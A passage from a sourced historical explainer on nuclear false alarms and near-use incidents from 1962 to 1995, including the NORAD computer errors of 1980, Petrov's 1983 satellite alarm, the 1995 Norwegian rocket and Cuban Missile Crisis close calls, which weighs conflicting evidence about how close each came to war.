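| 02:40 | | NORAD judges the information false |
| 02:49 | | The duty officer raises the call to a Threat Assessment Conference |
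| 02:51 | | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:53 | | The Atlantic Command mistakenly reports signs of submarine missiles |
| 02:54 | | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 02:57–02:58 | | The conference ends, and a minute later SAC ends its alert |

Few of the officers seem to have believed the screens for long. Brown wrote that the duty officers knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false, because the boards that displayed the computer's output also showed that the sensors had detected nothing. Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that the numbers also did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and that the command posts were seeing quite different things. The report that 220 missiles had already landed was also hard to believe at the Pentagon, which was undamaged.

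SAC's controller sent the crews to their aircraft all the same, as the instructions required. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) explained why to Carter. SAC had kept some armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, but by 1980 they all waited on the ground, so their crews had to get ready at any sign of missiles, even one that might later look unlikely.

The emergency command post aircraft near Washington also began to move automatically. It taxied into position for take-off, according to a White House fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980). By then the submarine missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, and the senior watch officer told the crew to wait in that position.

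The decision at 02:49 to call the higher conference is the hardest to understand, because NORAD had already judged the information false and, by the senators' account, every command post agreed. The senators explain that the duty officer called it "as a way of terminating the incident" and to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. According to Brown's memorandum, the duty officer also asked NORAD for an assessment then, although NORAD had given one nine minutes earlier.

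The Threat Assessment Conference widened the alarm by setting off precautions of its own, one of which kept the Pacific Command's aircraft in the air for several hours. The duty officer had used the conference, a step meant for possible attacks, to announce that there was no attack, apparently because the procedures gave officers no simple way to declare a display broken and ignore it.

### 6 June

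After the first alarm, NORAD installed software meant to catch the error, and the command centres opened a permanent telephone line so that staff could warn each other about false displays. NORAD also returned its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping the fault would recur so that staff could trace it.

The error returned on the afternoon of 6 June, and the new software did not catch it at once. SAC's screen showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the Pentagon's showed six, and the screen in Maryland showed 2,020. Two minutes later SAC sent its crews to start their engines again, although its staff had known for three days that NORAD's messages were unreliable.

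The Pentagon handled this alarm better than the previous one. The duty officer called a Missile Display Conference, NORAD reported no confidence in the data, and the conference ended four minutes after the first display. Odom told Brzezinski that day that the alarm had not escalated to a Threat Assessment Conference and that the emergency command post had not moved (White House, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack*, 1980). But SAC stayed on alert for another 13 minutes, until after the false numbers had stopped.

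### How much did the "human safeguards" do?

Brown had called the November alarm reassuring, because the system was designed to let human judgement "override computer mistakes". After the June alarms he had less confidence in the computers, though he still trusted the people. On 7 June he told Carter that the situation was "very serious", and that the "human safeguards" had worked well and he was strengthening them. He also wanted to make sure that repeated false alarms did not lead officers to ignore a real one. A week later he wrote that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information.

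Bartholomew (1980) took a similar view in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, telling the secretary of state that the computer was only a "burglar alarm" with no direct role in a decision to retaliate. Brezhnev had seen the human role as part of the problem. He told Carter that a computer might have caused the November error, but people had made the decisions that followed.

The record supports Brown's main point, since nobody ordered anything irreversible. It gives much less support to the idea that human involvement guarantees a sound response. On 3 June, officers could see that the sensors had found nothing and thought the numbers were wrong, but they still worked through their procedures for half an hour. Those procedures were based on the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, so a false display could keep the alarm going after people had stopped believing it.

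The June 1980 alarm was also easier to doubt than the one in November 1979, because its missile counts were implausible. In November, a coherent simulated attack had appeared on several command posts' screens at once.

Hart and Goldwater praised the controllers but wondered whether the staff could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. They noted "an air of confusion" on 3 June even after everyone had agreed that the data were false. They doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every case, and asked whether training gave controllers the right balance between following a checklist and using their judgement.

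### What NORAD and SAC changed

As a first repair, NORAD stopped using the faulty equipment after 6 June and switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. The backup gave every command centre the same information, but it lacked some displays that NORAD used to assess an attack in detail.

NORAD then redesigned the continuous message so that it showed only the state of the line and had no field for a missile count. It also installed a screen showing what it was sending to the other posts, and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning went out. If SAC called about missiles again, NORAD's staff could see the message SAC had received.

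NORAD also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short number from the contents of a message and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the message was altered on the way. The check can't detect an error made before the first calculation, such as a chip changing a 0 to a 2, so NORAD added programs that traced each message through every stage of its preparation.

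SAC also changed its instructions. Its duty officer previously had to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. Under the new rule, the officer normally had to compare NORAD's messages with the data coming directly from the sensors. According to Budura, SAC would now raise its posture only if NORAD reported medium or high confidence, or if the direct data showed an attack. This made SAC less likely to alert the bombers by mistake, but it could delay them in a real attack.

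On 13 June the Pentagon held a conference call to make sure all the commands understood the new procedures. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) records the call, but the key instruction is still blacked out in the version declassified in January 2025.

NORAD also got the separate test computers it had wanted before November. The new test facility in Colorado Springs, away from the underground headquarters, began work in September 1980. The purchase approvals took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), Congress's auditors at GAO expected the facility to prevent another error like November's, and the changes to the messages to prevent another like June's. They also found older problems in how the 427M system had been developed. Eight contractors and four Air Force offices had shared the work, and only one of those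 offices was at NORAD. The Pentagon had made NORAD use standard computers that did not meet its needs. NORAD planned to replace the system by 1988.

The investigators were never completely sure that the chip was at fault. In a July 1980 memorandum, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Brown also warned that an unrelated fault might cause another false alert. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that the warning system had continued to have failures after 1980, but that they had not set off alert measures.

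## What happened in the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian alarm of 1995?

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check than the American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, which officers could resolve by going back to the sensors, because it began with a satellite's detection. In the Russian alarm of 25 January 1995, a radar detected a real rocket, and officers had to work out where it was going.

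The evidence on both alarms is thin. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that there are almost no documents on Soviet accidents. Most of the information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

### How the Oko satellites looked for missiles

The Soviet Union began launching its first warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), in 1972 and put the system on combat duty in 1982 (Podvig, 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*). Their sensors could detect a burning missile motor against black space but not against the surface of the Earth, so each satellite watched the edge of the Earth from far off to one side, whereas American satellites looked down on the whole surface. Forden explains that a missile would stand out against space once it had climbed five or ten miles. At this grazing angle,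 sunlight reflected from cloud or snow also had to pass through a long stretch of air, which absorbed much of it.

Each satellite flew a long, narrow orbit twice a day, between about 600 and 39,700 km above the Earth. It had the right view of the American missile fields for only about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four satellites. The designers planned for nine so that several could watch the same fields at once and sunlight would be unlikely to blind them all.

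The system was below full strength in September 1983. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives the number of satellites as nine, but Podvig now counts seven, and his list of launches supports the lower figure. A satellite launched that April had failed by August, and another launched in July never reached its working orbit. Early satellites were often short-lived. Each carried an explosive charge to destroy it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 had blown up this way by the time the designers removed the charges in 1983.

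### Five launches from Montana

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, high above northern Europe. It was afternoon in Montana, where the United States kept Minuteman missiles around Malmstrom Air Force Base. Forden and colleagues calculated that a line from the satellite through Malmstrom would have pointed straight at the sun.

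Their best guess is that high clouds over the base reflected a concentrated beam of sunlight into the satellite's sensor. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but close to the autumn equinox the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up in a way that produced such a beam. Because the clouds were high, the light also passed through less of the air that would have dimmed it. The viewing angle that was supposed to suppress reflections had therefore produced a very strong one. As different clouds reflected the sun, the computer reported one launch, then more, up to five.

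This explanation is inferred from the geometry, but it fits what the Soviet authorities found and did. A high-level commission reportedly concluded that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. From 1984 the Soviet Union kept a satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic, where it could view the same missile fields from a second angle.

### What Petrov saw and reported

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge that night at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' control centre south of Moscow. He was an engineer who had worked on the warning system since the early 1970s. In an interview printed by the Sun Journal, he said 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up when the alarms sounded and looked towards his post above the control room. He used the intercom to order them back to their seats, and he recalled that his legs felt like cotton.

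The computer had classed the signals as a missile attack. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But the satellites also carried smaller telescopes, which gave the operators a separate picture that did not confirm a launch. Petrov told the command post of the early-warning army, the next level up, that he judged the alarm false.

In many retellings, Petrov kept the warning to himself. Forden wrote that he refused to pass it on, and Forden and colleagues wrote that he "took no action". Podvig's later account is more convincing. The computer appears to have sent the alarm up the chain automatically, as far as the General Staff, and Petrov's own recollections suggest that people there were calling him for more information. If so, he could not have stopped the alarm by staying silent. He added an assessment, which went up the same chain after the alarm.

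### Why he doubted the alarm

Petrov most often cited the small number of missiles as his reason. His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, and he said that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He also distrusted the system, which had been in full service for only nine months and was known for false alarms. He found it suspicious that the warning had passed through its 30 layers of verification so fast. He did not expect a surprise attack, even in a tense year. He also mentioned that ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

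The radar evidence was the weakest of these at the time. Soviet radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning of a missile that took about 30 to arrive. They would have detected nothing during the first half of a real attack, so the lack of a radar detection could reassure Petrov only later. The picture from the small telescopes was useful sooner, but it also came from the satellites, so it was a less independent check than radar.

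Petrov's argument from the small number of missiles was sensible, but it worked partly because the satellite's error showed only a few launches. Forden thinks that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles by mistake. Petrov's argument would certainly not have helped in 1979, when a simulated mass attack appeared on American screens.

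Petrov was also less certain than the popular story suggests. In a 2013 interview he said he had never been sure that night that the alarm was false. Chatham House, the London policy institute, suggests that he probably settled on one interpretation without realizing he was making a choice. If so, he may have come up with some of his reasons afterwards.

Petrov's training still mattered. He thought that his colleagues, whose education was purely military, would have reported an attack in his place. He knew enough about the system to question a warning that had passed its own checks, and he had a picture to compare with the warning. An operator without that knowledge or a picture would have been more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

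### What happened to Petrov

General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the missile defence and warning forces, at first praised Petrov and, by Petrov's account, promised him a reward. Petrov never received it and was instead reprimanded for not writing up the incident in the duty log. He believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat because the alternative was to admit that the military had rushed a flawed system into service.

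Some Western accounts say that the army forced Petrov out, which he denied. He moved to a less sensitive post, left the army in 1984 and went to work for the institute that had developed the warning system. He also had a nervous breakdown. Votintsev made the incident public in the 1990s. Petrov, who said he had simply done his job, received several international awards before and after his death in 2017.

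### Did he prevent a war?

Podvig thinks Petrov made the right decision but that the danger has been "somewhat exaggerated". Petrov's centre was at the bottom of the warning chain, below the command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Only the General Staff could act on a warning, and its duty officer would have had to set up a conference call with the political and military leaders, almost certainly including the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.

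If the Soviet leaders had taken the alarm seriously, their next step would have been a "preliminary command". In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command made it possible to send one but was not itself an order to fire. The leaders would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, which a reflection from a cloud could not cause. Even after a single explosion, they might have held back on the assumption that it was an accident.

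Soviet planners had considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it in favour of absorbing an attack and then retaliating. They did not need most of their missiles to survive. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to retaliate while an attack was still under way, but the procedure still relied on detecting the first explosions.

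Commanders also had experience of false alarms. On 13 January 1978 the head of a radar unit in the Far East ran its combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 a computer treated the path of an American missile, used for calibration, as real. Neither alarm led anyone to begin the retaliation procedure.

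In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the order as a mistake. This supports Podvig's view that Soviet officers did not trust their equipment blindly, though more centres would have needed to obey if the order had been genuine.

The main reply to Podvig is that September 1983 was an exceptionally bad time for a mistake. On 1 September Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet agents abroad were looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. Blair argued that the whole Soviet system was primed to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, thought the danger was that Soviet leaders would attack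 first because they believed the Americans might.

Part of Podvig's objection doesn't apply to Kalugin's point, because a rule about waiting for explosions before retaliating doesn't restrain a leader who decides to strike first. Podvig also accepts that the Soviet system technically allowed launch on warning, and in his earlier history he describes the 1972 plan for the warning network as one that could support it.

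There is no evidence that anyone above Petrov believed the alarm or considered acting on it. If he had wrongly confirmed the attack, radar should have started to show that he was wrong about 15 minutes after the first apparent launch, and after 30 minutes there would have been no explosions. A war was possible but unlikely, because the leaders would have had to abandon their usual procedure within that half hour, based on a warning from one new system.

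A more realistic consequence of a wrong report would have been a preliminary command, which would have removed an important barrier to launch in a month when both governments were already suspicious. Petrov's report may therefore still have prevented a dangerous step. He also could not have known that others would catch the error if he did not.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 21 December 1994 scientists at Norway's Andøya rocket range asked their foreign ministry to tell neighbouring countries about an upcoming launch. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident* (2018), the notice gave a period from 15 January to 10 February but no exact time, because the launch depended on the weather. The range had launched 607 research rockets since 1962. The new rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII built with American help to study the northern lights,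 was much bigger than the others.

The notice never reached the Russian radar crews. The museum's account says it went astray before reaching any Russian official. But an unnamed Russian general told the press that the foreign ministry had received it, taken a request to inform seafarers literally, and told sailors about the launch but not the military.

The rocket took off at about 9:24 a.m. Moscow time on 25 January 1995, and the warning radar at Olenegorsk, in north-western Russia, detected it. General Anatoly Sokolov of the warning forces later said that a missile of this kind could have reached Moscow on a different path, and that civilian and nuclear missiles look almost the same early in flight. Russian officers also had reason to take a single missile seriously, because they feared that an American submarine might open an attack by exploding one warhead high in the atmosphere to blind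 their radars. Petrov's argument that nobody starts a war with so few missiles would not have ruled out such an attack.

The radar crew followed their instructions and reported the launch. Nikolai Devyanin, an expert on the warning system, said the crew had no time to ask for advice and did not want to become scapegoats. They remembered Mathias Rust, the German teenager who in 1987 had flown a light aircraft past Soviet air defences and landed by Red Square. The report went to a duty general, who decided to send it to the highest levels, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*.

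Further radar tracking resolved the alarm by showing that the rocket was heading north towards the Arctic island of Spitsbergen, away from Russia. According to one account, it took eight minutes to establish this. A missile from a submarine in the Barents Sea could have reached Russia in ten. The rocket came down near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch, as planned.

The radar had worked correctly, although the federation calls the episode a "major malfunction" of the warning system. A second sensor would only have confirmed that the rocket was real, as with the Soviet training launch that worried NORAD in March 1980. The crew needed either the Norwegian notice or a few more minutes of data.

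The satellites could still help show whether a larger attack was following. Forden argues that they must have reassured President Boris Yeltsin, because they were watching the American missile fields around the clock and would have detected no launches there. By then the system had eight or nine satellites in the long orbits, plus one in a fixed position. But the Oko satellites could not detect missiles launched from submarines at sea, so they could rule out only part of the attack the officers feared.

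### How far did the alarm go?

The next day Yeltsin announced that he had used his "black suitcase" for the first time. This was the Cheget, a briefcase that connects the president to the military leadership and can send the preliminary command. He said he had immediately contacted the defence minister and the generals and followed the rocket's path with them.

Based on such reports, Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects this and many other accounts, which differ on how far the alert went and how dangerous it was. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote that the alarm reached the nuclear briefcase but reportedly not the launch crews. Vladimir Dvorkin, who headed a Russian defence ministry research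 institute, saw no danger. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told Congress that there had been "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert".

EUCOM, the US military's European Command, gives one of the more alarming versions, in which Russian submarine commanders received orders to prepare for combat. It also wrongly says that the incident reached the news a week later. The Russian agency Interfax reported the launch the same day, falsely claiming that Russia had shot the rocket down, and Yeltsin spoke about the briefcase the next day. This mistake is a reason to be cautious about the rest of EUCOM's account.

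Podvig doubts that the briefcase was used during the alarm. No well-informed person without a stake confirmed it, and he cites some evidence, including a message from Blair, that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the next day. There were motives for embellishing the story. The newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of Russia's nuclear power while the war in Chechnya was making its army look weak. Izvestia later reported that the missile defence forces, who faced a takeover by the Strategic Missile Forces, had used the incident to show the president how important they were.

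Yeltsin's motive to exaggerate does not prove that his story was false, and defence officials such as Dvorkin had a motive to play the incident down. The public evidence cannot settle whether Yeltsin opened the briefcase that morning. But no account reports that anyone issued the preliminary command. Even if Yeltsin held the conference he described, the forces apparently stayed in their peacetime state, unable to carry out a launch order. Podvig told Russia Matters he would rate the danger at about three out of ten.

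Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards. The Clinton administration later proposed a joint centre in Moscow where Russia and the United States would share warning data. Forden was sceptical because he thought Russia would never trust the United States to report its own attack. American officials admitted to him that in 1995 the centre would only have helped to pass on the launch notice, though the radar crews had needed that notice.

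Russia may now have less help from its satellites than it had then. The *Blog archive* of Podvig's website on Russian nuclear forces lists four working satellites of the newer generation in January 2024 and apparently three in March 2025. A post in December 2025 described the system as "not in good shape", although another a few days later suggested that the satellites might still be working. If the satellites cannot watch the American missile fields continuously, Russian officers would find it harder to rule out a larger attack when they detect a single unexplained rocket.

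## What stopped crews from using nuclear weapons in the Cuban Missile Crisis?

The American, Soviet and Russian false alarms began with sensors or computers, and the danger was that leaders would believe them. In October 1962 there was also a danger that crews who were physically able to use nuclear weapons would do so. The United States had found Soviet missiles in Cuba, and on 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade. Both countries had nuclear-armed forces at sea or on alert, some with very poor communications. Few weapons had coded locks yet, so a crew that wrongly concluded war had begun would usually not have needed a code to use its weapons.

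### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba on 1 October. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of which had a 15-kiloton nuclear warhead, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Burr and Blanton explained in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002) that the US Navy did not know about the nuclear torpedoes when it hunted the submarines.

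It is unclear when a captain was allowed to fire the nuclear torpedo. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, compares two books based on interviews with the submariners. The Russian journalist Aleksandr Mozgovoi reported that firing it required a special order from the defence minister. The retired American officer Peter Huchthausen described looser spoken rules, which Drent finds less credible. But the National Security Archive (2012) also describes oral instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack holed the hull. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who sailed aboard B-59, says in *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1997) that the written instructions allowed a captain to fire conventional weapons without orders when under armed attack.

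B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, had few ways of finding out whether there was a war. Moscow broadcast to the submarines at midnight local time, which was mid-afternoon near Cuba, so a captain had to come up to periscope depth in daylight to listen, with American aircraft searching overhead. Sending messages was even harder, and another of the four submarines needed 48 attempts to get one report through. The crews followed the crisis mainly through scraps of American public radio.

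On 27 October aircraft and then destroyers tracked B-59 and kept it from surfacing to charge its batteries. Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-interception team on board, recalled in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* that only emergency lighting still worked. He put the temperature at 45–50°C in the compartments and up to 60°C near the engines. He also said that carbon dioxide was approaching a deadly level and that men on duty fainted one after another.

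The Americans were dropping practice depth charges to tell the submarine to surface. On 24 October the United States had notified Moscow that four or five harmless explosions would be the signal. The Soviet commanders later said they never received the message. Drent writes that Savitsky did receive it, but apparently relies on Huchthausen's book, which Drent notes contains a lot of imagined dialogue. Knowing the signal might not have helped much. Aircraft and three destroyers dropped charges, so the crew probably heard many more than five, and Orlov remembered one blast as stronger than the rest. John Peterson, who served on one of the destroyers, accepted in 2002 that the charges might have sounded very different inside the submarine.

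According to Orlov, Savitsky lost his temper. He sent for the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to make it ready, shouting that the war might already have started. He then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

Other accounts place the worst moment after the submarine had surfaced that night. Savitsky and Arkhipov climbed to the bridge, where low-flying aircraft dazzled them with searchlights and seemed to open fire. Savitsky thought they were under attack and ordered the crew to dive urgently and prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signals officer with bulky equipment was blocking the narrow way down. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back.

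| Witness | Where he was | When he spoke | What he described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkhipov | On the bridge with Savitsky | 1997 | Searchlights and gunfire left the captain unable to give orders; nothing about preparing a nuclear torpedo |
| Orlov | Inside the submarine | Interviews published from 1995 | An order to ready the torpedo while under water |
| Ryurik Ketov | Commanding another submarine | 2012 | An order on the surface that never reached the torpedo officer |
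| Anatoly Leonenko, torpedo officer, and Viktor Mikhailov, navigator | Inside the submarine | Later recollections | An order under water; Leonenko adds a second one on the surface |

### How good is the evidence?

All of these accounts are from memory, and the earliest became public 33 years after the event. Arkhipov was the only one of these witnesses on the bridge. Savitsky died before the 1997 conference. American ships' logs from 1962 confirm the hunt, the practice charges and the surfacing, but the American crews could not hear what Savitsky said to his officers. The Soviet commanders left the incident out of a report they drafted in December 1962. The National Security Archive infers that they meant to keep it secret, but they could also have left it out because it was less dramatic than the witnesses described.

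Arkhipov's talk supports the others indirectly. He was angry with the newspaper that had first printed Orlov's story and accused it of trying to defame the Soviet navy's leaders, so he had good reason to deny the story if it was false, but he never did. Instead he asked why the submarine had not used its weapons, and described how a captain might have dived by instinct at the first salvo and never learned that the aircraft was firing wide. "That is war," he said. Savitsky had been too dazzled to give any order, and once he could see again it was clear that nobody was shooting at the submarine.

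Historians disagree about the gunfire. Arkhipov spoke of more than 300 shells. Mozgovoi's sources blamed Trackers, the carrier's small anti-submarine aircraft, but Drent points out that these had no machine guns and that the crews' reports mention no firing. Leonenko, however, blamed a Neptune, a larger patrol aircraft, so Drent's point about the Trackers does not settle the matter. Peace News, summarising Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, quotes an American signaller, Gary Slaughter, who remembered the Neptune dropping incendiary devices to light its photographs. Men who had just come up from a dark, stifling submarine could easily have mistaken the flashes for gunfire.

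The accounts also differ on how far the order got. Ketov said that nobody passed it to the torpedo officer. In Leonenko's version, Savitsky had already reached the control room and was preparing to fire at the destroyer Cony when Arkhipov shouted down to stop. Leonenko's account is more credible in that he was aboard and Ketov was not, but he was below deck and could not have seen what happened on the bridge. Savitsky probably called for the nuclear torpedo at least once, but there is much less evidence that the crew came close to firing it.

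### Did Arkhipov have a veto?

In the popular version, Soviet rules required three officers to agree before firing, and Arkhipov cast the only vote against. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* says this is how the story is "usually told" but warns that the details are controversial. Arms Control Wonk (2010) says instead that the three officers had promised each other to vote if they could not reach Moscow.

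Orlov recalled that the captain consulted two colleagues and then made the decision himself. He did not mention a vote. If Mozgovoi was right that the torpedo needed an order from the defence minister, even a unanimous vote would not have authorised its use. It is therefore doubtful that Arkhipov had a formal veto, and the witnesses' accounts do not fully support Thomas Blanton's remark at a 2002 conference, reported in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world".

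Arkhipov's standing is better established. He held the same rank as Savitsky and was the brigade's chief of staff, and Drent describes him as sharing command, so he could contradict the captain as a junior officer could not. In the account of the surface incident, he also had better information, because he was still on the bridge and could see the American signals. But he was aboard because the brigade had spread its staff officers among the four submarines, not to guard the nuclear torpedo, and only one submarine could have the chief of staff.

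B-59 may not have been the only close call at sea. Huchthausen, who served on the destroyer Blandy, wrote that its sonar operators mistook decoys from another Soviet submarine, B-130, for torpedoes, and that the crew prepared to fire. When B-130 surfaced, a sailor pointed a gun at it, and the submarine's captain readied his torpedoes. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that conditions at sea might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

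### The bear and the interceptors

Around midnight on 25 October, a sentry at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the klaxon that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off.

The intruder was a bear, but the pilots believed that war had begun. Volk Field's duty officer telephoned Duluth and learned that there was no attack, but by then the aircraft were starting down the runway. According to Perfect Duluth Day's *How Duluth Almost Started WWIII* (2005), a car raced out from the command centre and signalled the pilots to stop.

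A car was needed because the field had no control tower, according to War History Online's *The Time A Black Bear Nearly Set Off A Nuclear War*. The Air Force had rushed the small base into service for the crisis. Spreading interceptors over more airfields made them harder to destroy, but it also put nuclear weapons at places with makeshift wiring and no easy way to stop a take-off.

The story comes from Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*. MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII* later found a pilot, Dan Barry, who had waited on the tarmac that night and called it "serious business". The aircraft were F-106s with Genie missiles, which could destroy a whole formation of bombers. The F-106s could not have attacked the Soviet Union from Wisconsin, so the main danger was that a pilot who thought he was at war would fire at the wrong aircraft over North America. The F-106 had only one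 seat, so a second person in the cockpit could not be required to approve a launch. In Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota, Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, Sagan said that only the pilot's determination and training prevented the weapon from being used.

The duty officer at Volk Field could stop the mistake because he had a direct line to the place where the alarm had started. But the pilots could not hear the call, so without the car they would have taken off on an order their own base already knew was false.

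### The U-2 over Chukotka

On 27 October, the same day as the B-59 incident, Captain Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 spy plane from Alaska towards the North Pole. He lost his way on the return and strayed over Chukotka, in the far east of the Soviet Union. Soviet MiG fighters took off from two bases with orders to shoot him down, according to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*. Maultsby realised where he was when he picked up balalaika music and Russian voices on the radio.

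He had enough fuel for the planned flight but not for a 1,000-mile detour. At 1:28 p.m. Washington time he shut down his engine and began to glide. HistoryNet reports that the Air Force sent two F-102 fighters to guide him home and keep the MiGs out of American airspace. Earlier that week, when their squadron went on higher alert, crews had replaced the fighters' conventional weapons with nuclear air-to-air missiles. The fighters therefore carried nuclear weapons on a rescue mission, though no one had decided that the mission called for them.

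Maultsby got back to Alaska, and the American and Soviet fighters did not fight. No officer is known to have stepped in to prevent the use of a nuclear weapon, as Arkhipov and the Volk Field duty officer reportedly did in other incidents. If the MiGs had caught up with the U-2 near the F-102s, the American pilots would have had to choose within moments between firing a nuclear missile and leaving Maultsby undefended.

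Maultsby's flight is well documented. The National Security Archive (2008) published a map of his route that the journalist Michael Dobbs had found in the US National Archives. In Vanity Fair, Dobbs also drew on Maultsby's unpublished journals and interviews with other U-2 pilots. The Air Force's investigation was still secret at the time.

### The disputed launch order on Okinawa

John Bordne, a former Air Force missile mechanic, claims that crews on the Japanese island of Okinawa received an order to launch 32 nuclear cruise missiles on 28 October (Tovish, 2015, *The Okinawa Missiles of October*). By his account, the order arrived in code at the end of a routine radio broadcast, and every part of the code matched. But Captain William Bassett, the senior launch officer on the shift, noticed that American forces were not at DEFCON 1, the highest alert level, at which such an order should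 come. Three of his crew's four targets were also outside the Soviet Union, which seemed odd in a war with that country.

Bassett asked the command centre to repeat the broadcast, pretending he had not heard it clearly. The major there read out the same order again. At another site a lieutenant wanted to launch, and Bassett ordered armed men to shoot him if he tried. Bassett finally telephoned the major and asked him either to raise the alert level or to cancel the order, and the major cancelled it. If this account is true, the telephone call made the major consider whether he had meant to send the order, whereas asking for a repeat had only tested whether the message had come through correctly.

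*U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, a Kyodo News article carried by the Asia-Pacific Journal, reports that a second veteran anonymously confirmed Bordne's story. Blair also thought it plausible, because he knew of mistaken launch orders in 1967 and the early 1970s. In both cases, though, the codes or message format failed the crews' checks, whereas Bordne's story requires a mistaken order to have passed every check twice.

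The evidence against Bordne's account is stronger. For *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near-launch*, Stars and Stripes interviewed six other airmen who had served at the Okinawa sites, and all disputed the account. One, Gene Stirewalt, belonged to a team that checked the crews' work and would have expected to investigate such an incident. Air Force historians found no record of one. The newspaper also traced Kyodo's anonymous witness, who said he had been in the power room and had known nothing of a launch order until Bordne told him about it decades later.

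*Near Nuclear Launch* (Mindling, 2025) adds technical objections. George Mindling, a veteran of the same missile programme in Germany, found no sign that Pacific forces had even reached DEFCON 2. A former launch officer told him that the Okinawa crews had no launch keys, pouches or target lists. But that officer served there from 1965, and procedures could have changed by then.

An earlier interview raises further doubts. In 2012 Bordne and two colleagues described the same days to Mitchell, for *Seconds Away From Midnight*, without mentioning a launch order. One of them, Bill Horn, remembered a sealed bag of countdown instructions, which gives some support to Bordne's account of a pouch, but he said that his crew had waited for a telephone call that never came. Bordne asked Mitchell to write that the crews were not told their targets. He may have been protecting a secret, since he says the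 Air Force only later let him speak. Even if he was, it is hard to see how all 32 missiles could have been ready to launch, because the third man, Larry Havemann, was at an unfinished site where the crew would have had to improvise by loading the warheads and covering the launch doors with tarpaulins.

The launch order probably did not happen as Bordne describes it. Mindling accepts that something unusual may have happened on the shift and grown in Bordne's memory. The squadron's history might help, but Sagan told Stars and Stripes that a history with no mention of a launch order would not be strong evidence against one, because armed forces sometimes cover up embarrassing events.

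## How close did these incidents come to nuclear war, and what prevented it?

None of the incidents between 1962 and 1995 ended in a nuclear explosion, and writers who agree on most of the facts disagree about why. Some credit luck and a few individuals, others think the safeguards worked, and a third group thinks the safeguards help cause accidents.

### Luck and individual judgement

In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a Chatham House study, Lewis, Williams and colleagues examined 13 incidents from 1962 to 2002 and concluded that the risk of inadvertent nuclear use was higher than most people had thought. They argued that fear of retaliation alone could not explain the absence of nuclear war, because "individual decision-making, often in disobedience of protocol", had prevented it several times.

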